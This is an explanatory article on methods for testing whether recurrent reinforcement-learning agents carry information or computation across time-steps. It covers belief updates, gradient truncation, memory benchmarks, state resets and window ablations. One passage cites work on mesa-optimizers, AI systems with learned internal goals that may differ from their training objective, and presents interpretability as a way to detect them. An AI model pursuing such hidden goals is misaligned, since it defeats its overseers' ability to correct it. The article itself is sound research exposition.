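# Testing whether recurrent reinforcement-learning agents reuse information from earlier time-steps

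## What a recurrent agent can carry from one step to the next

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and reward. At each step the agent receives an observation from its environment, such as an image of a game board, and takes an action. The environment then changes and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. Some algorithms train the policy directly. Others train a Q-function, which estimates the value of each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

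Many agents run on recurrent neural networks, which keep a hidden state: a set of numbers that the network computes at one step and takes back as input at the next. *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the usual form,

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t),

where x_t is the observation at step t (often together with the previous action), h_{t-1} is the hidden state from the step before, and f is the update that training shapes. The remaining layers read the action from h_t, so anything the agent retains from its past has to pass through the hidden state. That does not mean anything useful does. The agent may ignore what arrives, or work everything out again from the current observation, and someone watching it play could not tell the difference.

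The simplest f multiplies the observation and the old state by a matrix of learned weights and squashes the result into a fixed range. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, describe why such networks learn poorly over long sequences: the training signal shrinks or explodes as it travels back through many steps, and units get stuck at the ends of their range. Gated networks are the standard remedy. A gate is a set of multipliers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM) the gates act on a second store, the cell state:

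new cell state = forget gate × old cell state + input gate × new content.

A forget gate near 1 preserves a number almost unchanged for many steps, and one near 0 erases it. Another gate controls how much of the cell state appears in h_t. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly but has a single store. The "hidden state" of an LSTM means both the cell state and h_t, so clearing only one leaves memory in the other. Because the gates can erase the state at any step, an agent may receive a carried state and discard it immediately.

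### Environment steps and inner steps

Some agents run the recurrent update several times before each action, which gives them two clocks. Dang and Rawlinson (2025), in *HRM-Agent*, call these environment time and recurrent time; Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, call each run of the update a tick. An environment step is one cycle of observation and action. An inner step is one pass of the recurrent update inside that cycle. With three inner steps per environment step, the arrangement looks like this:

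```
observation 1 → inner step → inner step → inner step → action 1

│
                                  carried state, or a reset

↓
observation 2 → inner step → inner step → inner step → action 2
```

Within each row, the observation stays fixed while the network repeatedly processes it. When a new observation arrives at the start of the next row, the designer can have the network start from the values it held at the end of the previous row (a carried state) or from zero, a constant or random numbers (a reset state). An agent with a reset state can do a lot of recurrent computation within each row and still carry nothing over to the next. Evidence that inner steps help an agent therefore doesn't show that it builds on earlier environment steps.

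In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026), agents play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. By design, the agents make a single pass through the network per environment step, so any longer chain of computation has to run across steps rather than within one.

### Partial observability and belief

Memory matters most obviously under partial observability, where one observation does not reveal everything relevant about the environment's state. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, formally define this as the case where the current observation and action predict the next observation and reward less well than the whole history does. The T-Maze, one of the test problems in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of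 recurrent RL agents* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022), is a simple example. The agent's first observation shows whether treasure lies up or down at a distant junction. The agent then walks a corridor of 50 squares or more without seeing this information again, and has to turn the right way at the end.

The ideal memory for such a task is the belief, the probability of each possible state of the environment given the whole history of observations and actions. One might expect to need that history in order to keep the belief up to date, but the previous belief is enough. After an action a and a new observation o′, the update is

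b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action takes the environment from state s to state s′, O(o′ | s′) is the probability of seeing o′ in s′, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The sum uses the old belief to predict how probable each s′ is after the action. Multiplying by O(o′ | s′) then gives more weight to the states in which the agent is more likely to see o′.

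Suppose that signposts in a maze are right four times out of five, and that an agent starting from even odds reads "up" on one of them. Its belief in "up" becomes 0.8. If a second, independent signpost also reads "up", the belief rises to (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 0.94. The agent can make this second update from its current belief of 0.8 and the new reading, without remembering the first signpost. This works because the past affects the future only through the present state, so an observation provides no further information once the agent has used it to update its belief.

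The belief at each step is thus a function of the previous belief and the latest action and observation, which is the form of a recurrent update. This parallel is why Lambrechts and colleagues look for beliefs in a network's hidden states. However, a network can perform well while carrying much less information than the full belief. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks to predict reward in a task with 25 unobserved states, where a smell signals a reward that sometimes doesn't arrive. Networks with only two units learned to estimate value accurately, although their states resembled the belief less than those of larger networks did.

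### Two kinds of reuse

The T-Maze requires an agent to reuse information. At the junction, the agent must act on a signpost it saw earlier, which it cannot recover from its current observation however much computation it does there.

A recurrent agent can also reuse computation, even when each observation contains all the information it needs. For example, an agent might see an entire maze from above, with its own position and the goal marked. After the agent finds a route and takes one step along it, the rest of the route is usually still good. The agent can continue along it or search the maze again, and a thorough search would lead to an equally good move. Reusing the earlier work saves time or effort, or gives the agent a better route if the network is too shallow to finish the search within one environment step.

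Anokhin and colleagues describe when an agent can benefit from reusing earlier computation. Consecutive steps must belong to the same problem, and it helps if easy steps come before a hard decision. An agent walking down a corridor, for example, has little to decide and may use the time to refine its plan. If every step poses a new problem that needs an immediate answer, earlier computation doesn't help later. If the map of the maze disappears after the first step, a stored route becomes information rather than just saved computation, because the agent can no longer work out the route again.

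Reuse of computation is of interest partly because a plan that persists inside the network from step to step is something an investigator might find, read and perhaps change. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) connect this with mesa-optimizers, AI systems that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning and whose goals may differ from the training objective. They suggest that understanding how networks plan and represent their objective could be key to detecting or correcting such a mismatch. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) are motivated by the simpler problem that agents may accomplish hard tasks in ways people struggle to foresee. Dang and Rawlinson are concerned with performance, and argue that an agent in a changing environment needs continuity of intent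 to work efficiently.

### Three claims about the hidden state

"The agent uses its memory" can mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before:

1. The state contains something from earlier steps.
2. The agent's actions depend on it.
3. The agent does better, or works less, because of it.

To test whether a network's state contains a particular fact, researchers usually train a probe, a simple and usually linear model that predicts the fact from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce). A probe that succeeds on fresh data shows that the activations contain the fact, but not that the network uses it. Hennig and colleagues fitted linear readouts to untrained networks, and these explained 38% and 41% of the variance in the correct beliefs on two versions of their task, compared with 61% and 67% after training. A random recurrent network's activations depend on its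 recent inputs, so they contain traces of the past before the network has learned to use them.

Showing that actions depend on the contents of the agent's state requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. An ablation is an intervention that removes something, for example by setting it to zero. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict their Sokoban agent's future movements with a probe that scored 72.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. When they edited the activations to change the probe's output, the agent's action followed in only 7.1% of cases on average, or 20.7% if success with any one of the alternative directions counted. This result neither proves nor rules out that the agent's actions depend on the information the probe reads. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues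 edited individual channels of the same agent's state instead and succeeded in 53.2% of cases. They note that the channels for the agent's own movement matter only while it is not pushing a box.

An agent's actions can also depend on its memory without benefiting from it. *μVLA* (2026) describes a robot policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. This one carries 64 memory vectors between steps. In a shell game, where the robot has to keep track of a hidden object, one version with memory succeeded in 83 of 100 episodes, while a memoryless version that saw its training data in the same order succeeded in 90. Replacing the memory with random noise sharply lowered success on every task that the robot had otherwise handled reasonably well. Some of that drop is disruption, because the network never met such noise in training. The actions still depended on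 the memory, though it brought no visible advantage in the shell game.

The third claim depends on the words "because of it". Tao and colleagues compared agents that control simulated walking bodies, and hid part of the body's state from some of the agents. In several of these tasks, recurrent agents that saw only part of the state outperformed memoryless agents that saw all of it. Memory cannot supply more information than the full state, so the recurrent network must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making learning easier. They therefore look for "memory improvable" tasks, where an agent with more information about the state does clearly better than one with less and other factors are roughly equal.

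When an agent can see the whole state of its environment, carrying information forward may help by saving computation. HRM-Agent, a maze-solving agent, reaches the goal in about 99% of episodes whether its recurrent state is carried forward or reset, so its final success rate doesn't show whether earlier computation helped. Anokhin and colleagues varied the number of layers while holding computation per step roughly constant. At their smallest budget, the best Sokoban agent with a carried state had four layers and outscored the best agent without one, which had eight. The recurrent agents may have benefited from their LSTM components in that comparison, but the advantage of fewer layers also appeared in a simpler network, where the recurrent and non-recurrent versions differed in architecture only by one connection from the previous step.

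### What training rewards a network for storing

Whether a network stores anything on purpose, so to speak, depends on how its designers trained it. Training works by gradients: the algorithm computes how a small change to each weight would alter the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. In a recurrent network the same weights also produced every earlier hidden state, and backpropagation through time traces the error at step t back through all of them. The contribution from an earlier step k is

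(∂L_t/∂h_t) × (∂h_t/∂h_{t-1}) × … × (∂h_{k+1}/∂h_k) × (∂h_k/∂θ),

where L_t is the error at step t and θ stands for the weights. This term changes how the network processes the observation at step k to suit what happens at step t. In the T-Maze it is what teaches the network to store the signpost. The formula also shows why long memories are hard to learn: if each factor in the middle is about 0.9, fifty of them multiply to about 0.005. A forget gate close to 1 keeps the product from collapsing.

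Tracing every error back to the first step is computationally demanding, so most implementations use truncated backpropagation through time, which traces errors back through a window of only the last T steps. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits this method to Williams and Peng in 1990. According to *From Eye-blinks to State Construction* (2020), learning a long dependency requires a comparably long window. Truncation may also cause other problems. In *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (2024), recurrent Q-functions trained with truncated gradients remained sensitive to earlier observations that held no useful information.

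If the designers cut the gradient at every environment step, only the term for the present step remains. Training then treats the incoming state as a fixed input, much like a second observation. The network learns to use the state it receives, but no gradient trains it to produce a state that is more useful at later steps.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways that a network's earlier computation can help at later steps. In pre-caching, the network computes something of no present use because later steps will need it. With breadcrumbs, the features that are useful now also happen to be useful later. Cutting gradients to earlier positions, which they call myopic training, removes the incentive for pre-caching. In an artificial task where one answer in ten required a sum over ten earlier inputs, each passed through a sine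 function, the error was 0.016 after ordinary training and 0.97 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. In small language models, the two kinds of training differed much less, though the difference grew with model size. All of these models were transformers, which read stored activations from earlier positions instead of passing one state along, so the results apply to recurrent agents only by analogy.

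*μVLA* offers a closer comparison, although its robot learned by imitating demonstrations, not from reward. Average success on five training tasks was 0.57 when the gradient was cut at every step and 0.84 when it could flow within a window of two steps. Nearly all of the difference came from tasks in which a cue disappeared before the robot had to use it. Success rose from 0.09 to 0.86 when the robot had to remember a shape and a colour, while both versions reached 0.99 on a task of moving an object and bringing it back. Longer windows were not always better, as a window of eight steps gave 0.57 again. The two-step window helped even though the gap between cue and choice can last five steps. This may be because the model predicts eight actions ahead at every step, so the cue already affects the error around the time it disappears. Passing the gradient back one step could then be enough to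 teach the network to remember the cue.

Cutting gradients between time-steps should hurt reuse of computation less than it hurts memory for past observations. The signpost in a T-Maze has no bearing on the next move along the corridor, so training on that move alone does little to make a network keep it, but a route computed for one move will usually be useful for the next. Recurrent state can also be useful when the recurrent weights are untrained. Hennig and colleagues fixed these weights at random values in some networks and trained only the readout, and for a range of initial settings the networks estimated value nearly as well as fully trained ones. HRM-Agent's training passes no gradients between environment steps, so if its carried state helps with a later move, no training signal rewarded storing it for that purpose.

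## Choosing a task and a comparison that can answer the question

An investigator can detect reuse only on a task where it changes what the agent does, whatever the network learned to store. A task with a hidden cue, such as the T-Maze, tests reuse of information, while a fully visible task that requires a long computation, such as Sokoban, tests reuse of computation. If the task changes partway through, the investigator can also see whether the agent revises what it stored or keeps using it after it is out of date.

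| Task | What success shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A cue disappears before the agent must act on it (T-Maze) | Information from an earlier step reached the action | Whether it travelled in the hidden state or in the environment |
| Everything is visible, but the solution takes a long computation (Sokoban) | The agent can do the computation or has learned a good substitute | Whether it spread the work over several environment steps or started afresh at each one |
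| A new cue replaces the old one (Endless T-Maze, below) | The agent acts on the latest cue | If it fails, whether the old cue persisted or the agent never learned the task |
| A visible problem changes partway (a maze with moving doors) | The agent can find a new route | Whether it repaired the old route or searched again |

Even a hidden cue needs some care. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, warn that an agent may appear to have long-term memory because the task allows a shortcut. They measure the distance between a cue and the decision that depends on it by a "correlation horizon",

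ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1,

where the cue appears at step t_e and ends Δt steps later, and the agent has to use it at step t_r. If the agent can still see the cue when it acts, ξ is 1. Some agents receive their last few observations together, such as four frames of a video game. If that window holds K observations, any cue with ξ ≤ K is still in the agent's current input, and success is no evidence about the hidden state. The shortest horizon in the task therefore has to exceed K. A long average horizon is not enough, because an agent could do well on the short cases alone.

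It also helps to know how much memory could improve an agent's score. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Battleship in which the agent fires at squares on a grid and sees only whether its last shot hit. A memoryless agent with the same observations sets the floor. An agent that receives a table of all its earlier hits and misses sets the ceiling, since the table contains everything that a memory could supply. Showing an agent the ships would set the ceiling too high, because no memory of past shots reveals where they all are. Scores are hard to interpret without these reference points, and *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) likewise recommends comparing each task with a fully observable version of it.

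### When old information becomes wrong

Most memory benchmarks reward an agent for remembering a cue until the end of the episode. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can also replace an old cue with a new one. Their Endless T-Maze joins several corridors end to end. On the first step of each corridor, the agent sees whether to turn left or right at the next junction. After that, it sees only how far along the corridor it is. Once a new cue appears, the previous one is no longer useful. The reward is 1 for a correct turn, −1 for a wrong turn and −0.01 for any other step. With one corridor, this is the ordinary T-Maze, which only requires the agent to keep a cue, so adding corridors tests whether it can also replace one.

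The study compared five agents, all trained with PPO, a standard algorithm for improving a policy directly. One used an LSTM. GTrXL is a transformer that keeps stored activations from earlier steps. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) stores traces that fade exponentially, and Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) learns which parts of a stored matrix to strengthen or weaken. The fifth agent was a feedforward network with no memory. The corridors either all had the same length or had random lengths up to a maximum. These are the success rates for a length, or maximum length, of 10, averaged over ten training runs:

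| Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 3, fixed length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 5, fixed length | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 10, fixed length | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1, random length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 3, random length | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
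| 5, random length | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 10, random length | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Two agents, FFM and SHM, can keep a cue but apparently fail to replace it. With random lengths, FFM's score falls from 1.00 on one corridor to zero on three, and SHM's falls from 0.91 to 0.06. FFM does well when the lengths are fixed, which Shchendrigin and colleagues take to mean that its way of forgetting works only when events are predictable. GTrXL does little better than guessing on a single corridor, so its failures on longer mazes don't show whether it can replace a cue. The LSTM agent does well almost everywhere and succeeded in every episode in all eight settings with a length of 5.

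To find out why, they replaced the LSTM with simpler recurrent layers and changed the number and length of corridors between training and testing. A plain recurrent network without gates handled only a few of these changes. A GRU handled different numbers of corridors and, to a limited degree, different lengths, but the LSTM handled different lengths better. They conclude that a learned forgetting mechanism is important for replacing old content.

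Their second task, Color-Cubes, is harder. The agent has to fetch cubes by colour on a small grid, and sees the cubes only when a search begins or when one of them jumps to a new square. In the hardest version, it sees the new positions after a jump but not the colours, and has to work out which cube moved. All five agents scored zero on both versions with three cubes. On a version with one cube, where nothing in memory needs replacing, the LSTM agent scored 0.52 while FFM, SHM and GTrXL all scored 1.00. We can't tell from the zeros whether the agents couldn't update their memory or couldn't learn the task. Testing an agent that saw every cube at every step would have helped to show which.

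Some of the zero scores in the Endless T-Maze are puzzling for a similar reason. If the cues are independent coin flips, an agent that always followed the first cue would pass the first junction and have an even chance at each of the next two, so it would complete three corridors in a quarter of episodes. An agent that guessed at every junction would complete them in an eighth. FFM's score of 0.00 is below both, so following an outdated cue cannot fully explain it. The memoryless agent also did worse than guessing on a single corridor of random length.

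Differences in training may partly explain why FFM and SHM did worse than the LSTM agent. Every agent trained for 2 million environment steps, but the batch sizes in the study's appendix imply about 39,000 weight updates for the LSTM agent and only about 1,500 for FFM, SHM and the memoryless agent. The comparison between LSTM, GRU and plain recurrent layers is probably better evidence, since those agents are variants of one another. The study therefore gives good evidence that gates help a recurrent network replace old cues, but weaker evidence that FFM and SHM cannot replace them.

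### Memory outside the network

A network with no hidden state can pass a memory test, as Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues found in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019). Their agents, which could move their gaze around a simulated screen, saw two flashes separated by a random interval of 10 to 100 frames (about 0.2 to 1.7 seconds). They then had to wait for the same length of time before looking at a target. An LSTM agent did this almost perfectly, even for intervals not used in training. A feedforward agent also learned the task, but more slowly. Its timing varied more, was biased towards the middle of the range, and generalised less well to new intervals.

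The feedforward agent kept time by moving its gaze. Its gaze started along a fixed path at the first flash and switched at the second to another path, which led to the target. After a longer interval, the gaze had moved further along the first path, and the agent lengthened the rest of its route to match. The image depends on where the agent is looking, so its current observation indicated roughly how much time had passed. The LSTM agent's gaze stayed near the centre between the flashes whatever the interval, while activity in its cell state rose and then fell like a counter. Deverett and colleagues call the feedforward solution "autostigmergy", after stigmergy, the way some animals coordinate by leaving traces in their surroundings. The feedforward network's activations also varied with the interval, so a probe might well find elapsed time in a network that stores nothing.

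The same trick could make a T-Maze fail as a test of memory. If the corridor is two squares wide, an agent can walk on the left after one cue and on the right after the other, then use its position at the junction to determine which way to turn. If the network receives the agent's previous action as an input, the agent can also carry information to the next time-step by choosing between two actions that have the same effect.

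An agent can also leave traces in its environment. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid using only the current observation. In one experiment, an agent that had 256 weights per action and left a fading trail outperformed a larger agent that left no trail. By "memory" they mean the number of weights an agent needs, so this is evidence that the environment can make up for a smaller network, but it does not measure how much information passed from one step to the next. The effect was stronger when they drew the shortest path on the grid in advance, but that path is a map rather than a record of the agent's past.

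The control for all this follows from the two routes that a cue can take to the action. One runs through the hidden state. The other runs through anything the agent did that still affects what it sees. Suppose the cue is equally likely to be "up" or "down". An agent that acts only on its observation o at the moment of choice can be right at most this often:

1/2 + 1/4 × Σ_o | P(o | up) − P(o | down) |.

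These probabilities depend on how the agent behaves on the way to the junction. If it always walks on different sides after the two cues, the sum is 2 and the agent can be right every time. If each observation at the junction is equally likely after either cue, the sum is 0 and no memoryless agent can beat 50%.

An investigator should therefore train a feedforward agent on the same inputs and use its score as the baseline, even if guessing would score lower. The recurrent agent may use the environment differently, so it is also worth recording what it sees at the moment of choice and training a classifier to predict the cue from those observations. If the classifier succeeds, the environment still carries information about the cue. The investigator can then remove that information by moving the agent to a standard position and heading just before the choice, or by erasing its trail. In the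 timing task, returning the gaze to the centre at the second flash would have removed the feedforward agent's record of the interval.

Martin and colleagues propose a related control, an "artifactless copy" of the environment, with enough added randomness that no observation makes an earlier one certain. This condition is too weak for testing a hidden state, because an observation that indicates the correct cue nine times out of ten meets it and still lets a memoryless agent score 90%.

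### Which agent to compare with

A feedforward agent is useful for checking the environment, but comparing it with a recurrent agent is a poor way to measure reuse because the two differ in several ways at once, including how easily they learn. For example, Tao and colleagues used a task in which a rover has to test rocks and collect the good ones. Their "perfect memory" agent's input included the latest reading from every rock, but they still gave it a recurrent network because it learned better that way.

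Failure is just as ambiguous. Schlegel and colleagues trained GRUs on a T-Maze in which the agent must also track which way it is facing. They varied how the previous action entered the update while keeping the number of weights roughly equal. A network with 10 hidden units did well when the action multiplied the other inputs, but a network with 17 units that added the action instead had not learned the task after 300,000 steps. The larger network had more room to store the cue, so it probably failed because its update was hard to train.

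A closer comparison is a recurrent network whose state is reset at the start of every environment step, in both training and testing. It has the same gates and the same number of weights and inner steps as the agent under test, but carries no values from one environment step to the next. Resetting an agent that was trained with a carried state is a different test, because that agent may have learned to depend on the carried state.

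The two networks still differ in depth. With N inner steps per environment step, an agent that carries its state can make up to N × t updates before its action at step t, while the reset agent makes only N. On a fully visible task, the benefit of those extra updates is reuse of computation, which can be measured by adding a third agent that resets its state but takes more inner steps. If a reset agent needs M inner steps to match an agent that carries its state and uses N, carrying the state saves about M − N inner steps at each environment step. On a T-Maze where the environment cannot carry information about the cue to later steps, the reset agent stays at 50% however large M is.

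### What extra inner steps can do

Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Iterative Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much an agent gains from extra inner steps alone. Their recurrence runs only within an environment step. Whenever the network receives an observation, its hidden state c starts at zero, and the network applies the same update N times before acting:

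c_{i+1} = f_i × c_i + (1 − f_i) × I_i.

Here i counts inner steps, I_i is new content computed from the observation and the current state, and f_i is a gate. c starts at zero again at each new observation, so none of the results can come from state carried over from earlier observations.

Two of the tasks are fully visible puzzles. In Boxpick, an agent carries boxes to targets on a grid. In Lights Out, pressing a switch flips its neighbours, and the agent has to produce a given pattern. The test problems need more moves than the training problems. Increasing the inner steps from one to ten improved performance up to eightfold on the hardest box-moving and robot-manipulation tasks, but helped little on navigation tasks. On Boxpick, five steps often gave the best result.

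They also compared a recurrent network that took five inner steps to a plain feedforward network of similar size and to a deep residual network, in which blocks of layers add their output to their input. The residual network had about five times as many weights as the recurrent one and used about twice the computation. In one version of Boxpick, the agents learned to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the opposite quarter. The recurrent network solved 97.4% of these problems, the residual network 58% and the plain network 37%. On a 4-by-5 Lights Out board, they solved 71.9%, 0.2% and 0.5% respectively.

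An agent with more inner steps might do better because it explores better and so collects more useful training data. To check this, Ghugare and colleagues trained one agent entirely on data that another had collected. The largest improvement came from giving the learner five inner steps, even when the agent collecting the data had only one. The form of the update also mattered. Replacing their own update with an LSTM worked slightly better, but repeating a residual block the same number of times did not give the same benefit, so the gates seem to make the extra steps easier to use.

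Limited computation may act like partial observability, which could explain why recurrent policies help even on fully observable tasks. A shallow network is therefore a natural place to look for reuse of computation. Boxpick may be a poor task for this test, however, because its hard decisions come early, when the carried state has had little time to accumulate useful information. Temporarily switching from a five-step agent to a one-step agent reduced performance most in the first half of the episode.

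### A large gap without any reuse

The five-step recurrent network's hidden state starts from zero at every environment step, so it can't carry information from one environment step to the next. If this network scores 97.4% on Boxpick and the plain feedforward network scores 37%, none of the 60-point gap comes from reusing earlier environment steps through the hidden state, even though the scores might suggest it.

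Some of the gap probably comes from depth, since the deeper residual network scores 21 points more than the plain one. The recurrent network, which is also deep, scores another 39 points more than the residual network, even though the residual network has more weights and uses more computation. Part of that difference seems to come from the recurrent network being easier to train. Halfway through training, the recurrent network was at 94.8% and the residual network at 29%. The residual network then doubled its score and may still have been improving when training stopped. In another version of Boxpick, the residual network was ahead at the halfway point, by 89.1% to 82.6%, and finished slightly behind. The exact split between the 21 and 39 points is uncertain, because there were only five runs of each network and the standard error on the residual network's 58% score is about 11 points.

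Suppose a version that carries its state between environment steps scores 98%. That is 61 points better than the feedforward network but only 0.6 points better than the reset network with five inner steps, a difference well within the noise. The reset network leaves almost no room for improvement, so this result would not show that the carried state is useless.

A better test would give both versions a single inner step, which leaves the reset agent much more room to improve, and measure how far carrying the state closes the gap to the five-step agent. If it closed the gap completely, the carried state would be about as useful as four extra inner steps per environment step. The 4-by-5 Lights Out board would also leave more room, since the reset agent fails there more than a quarter of the time even with five inner steps. Even then, carrying the state might have helped mainly by making the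 network easier to train. The investigator has to remove the carried state from the trained agent to find out whether the agent relies on it.

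## Removing or replacing the hidden state

An investigator can test whether a trained agent relies on its hidden state by removing or replacing that state and checking whether the agent's behavior changes.

| Procedure | What it isolates | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the state at every environment step | The effect of everything carried between steps | Actions depend on the state |
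| Reset it once, partway through an episode | When the carried state matters and how quickly the agent can replace it | Actions depend on the state at that moment |
| Rebuild it at every step from the last m observations (window ablation) | The effect of observations from before the window | Actions depend on those older observations |
| Swap in a state from another episode | The effect of what the state contains | The state contains a particular fact, and actions depend on it |
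| Train a new agent with resets | How well an agent can do without a carried state | Carrying a state makes the agent better |

Retraining produces a new agent, while the other procedures keep the network's weights and change only the state it receives. The altered and unaltered agents should play the same episodes with the same random seeds, so that chance differences aren't mistaken for an effect of memory. The investigator also has to account for everything that carries information from earlier time-steps, including an LSTM's cell state and any previous actions or recent frames in the agent's input.

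### Resetting the state

The investigator can reset the hidden state to its value at the start of an episode, usually zero, whenever a new observation arrives. The network then takes its usual number of inner steps and acts. If the actions never change, the agent doesn't use its carried state on that task. If they do change, the actions depend on the state, but not necessarily on information about the past. For example, a hidden unit that settles at 0.7 in every episode holds no information about what happened in a particular episode, but later layers may rely on it as a constant, in which case setting it to zero would disrupt the agent.

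An investigator can learn more from a single reset, because its effect depends on when it happens. In a T-Maze, a reset after the signpost has disappeared should leave the agent guessing at the junction. In a fully visible maze, the agent can work out its route again, and the number of steps this takes roughly indicates how much computation the state had saved. A reset just before a new cue appears is a good control. In the Endless T-Maze, the agent no longer needs the old cue by then, so any loss of performance must come from disruption.

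Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, erased the hidden state of an agent that controls a simulated robot arm defending a goal in air hockey. The agent sees the puck for a tenth of a second, then the puck disappears but keeps moving. The arm doesn't move until the puck disappears, so the agent can't use the arm's position to record the puck's path. When the puck was out of sight for 0.4 seconds, the agent saved 96.0% of shots with its state intact and 50.2% with its state erased at the moment the puck disappeared.

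Disruption could account for some of that drop, but the reset agent still did better than a separately trained memoryless agent, which saved 33.3%, and far better than an arm that did nothing, which saved about 4%. A badly disrupted network would probably have done worse. A reset while the puck was still visible would have been a useful control. One figure caption describes such a reset as harmless, but according to the text, no reset took place in episodes without a blackout, so the unchanged results in those episodes are not evidence that it is harmless.

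Recovery is difficult to time because a reset agent acts differently and so ends up in different situations. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of feedback in simulated drones. A pilot or safety system briefly takes over the steering while the recurrent network continues to process observations. After the drone's own policy regains control, the drone is more likely to collide, and probes recover less about the task from the network's hidden state. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the altered state leads to different actions, which change the flight path and therefore the next updates to the state. A network designed to account for interruptions reduced later collisions by 74%.

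An investigator can separate the direct effect of resetting the hidden state from the effect of the worse situations the agent then reaches. To do this, the investigator runs a copy of the network with a reset hidden state alongside the intact agent. Both receive the same observations, but only the intact agent's actions affect the environment. The number of steps before the copy again chooses the same actions as the intact agent measures how quickly the state recovers. Letting the reset agent act for itself then shows the total drop in performance, including the part caused by reaching worse situations.

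### Rebuilding the state from recent observations

Window ablation limits how far back the agent's information can come from:

1. Keep the last m observations, along with any previous actions that the network takes as input.
2. At each environment step, set the hidden state to its usual starting value.
3. Run the network through the m observations in order, ending with the current one, and let it act from the resulting state.
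4. Repeat with different values of m and compare the scores.

With m = 1, this is the same as resetting the state at every step. When m is at least the length of the episode, the rebuilt state is identical to the carried one, so the scores should match. Comparing them is a useful check on the code, which has to handle the early steps correctly, when there are fewer than m observations.

On a fully visible task, a short window also reduces the number of hidden-state updates before each action, so a drop in score may reflect lost computation rather than lost information from the past. Building the state from m copies of the current observation helps to distinguish these explanations, since it allows the same number of updates without any past information.

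In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) found evidence of long memory in simulated robots that had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house. The robots knew their own position and heading and the location of the goal, but could discover walls only by bumping into them. They succeeded in 95.1% of episodes with their full state and in almost none with m = 1. Performance kept improving until the window reached about 1,000 steps, half the maximum length of an episode. Wijmans and colleagues also trained new agents with limited windows. The longest window they could manage in training, 256 steps, was not enough to match an agent with unlimited memory. These agents had practised with rebuilt states, so unfamiliarity with such states does not explain their shortfall.

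Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, used window ablation to check Temporal Range, which estimates how far back a policy uses observations by measuring how sensitive its outputs are to them. They trained policies with PPO for 10 million steps, then rebuilt the policies' states with window sizes m = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. They tested a GRU, an LSTM, and two recurrent designs for long sequences, LEM and LinOSS.

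In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and can see nearly everything it needs. Stateless CartPole hides part of this information, and a noisy version also makes the observations less accurate. RepeatFirst asks for a value that appeared at the start of the episode, and Copy-k asks for the observation from exactly k steps earlier. These are the best scores with a rebuilt state, and the windows that produced them:

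| Task | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.00 (m = 4) | 1.00 (m = 1) | 1.00 (m = 1) | 1.00 (m = 64) |
| Stateless CartPole | 0.83 (m = 8) | 0.96 (m = 8) | 0.50 (m = 16) | 1.00 (m = 16) |
| Noisy Stateless CartPole | 0.81 (m = 16) | 1.00 (m = 16) | 0.77 (m = 16) | 0.66 (m = 8) |
| RepeatFirst | 1.00 (m = 1) | 0.68 (m = 8) | 0.72 (m = 16) | 0.94 (m = 16) |
| Copy-1 | 0.99 (m = 4) | 1.00 (m = 2) | 0.65 (m = 2) | 0.75 (m = 4) |
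| Copy-3 | 0.61 (m = 16) | 1.00 (m = 8) | 0.55 (m = 4) | 0.23 (m = 4) |
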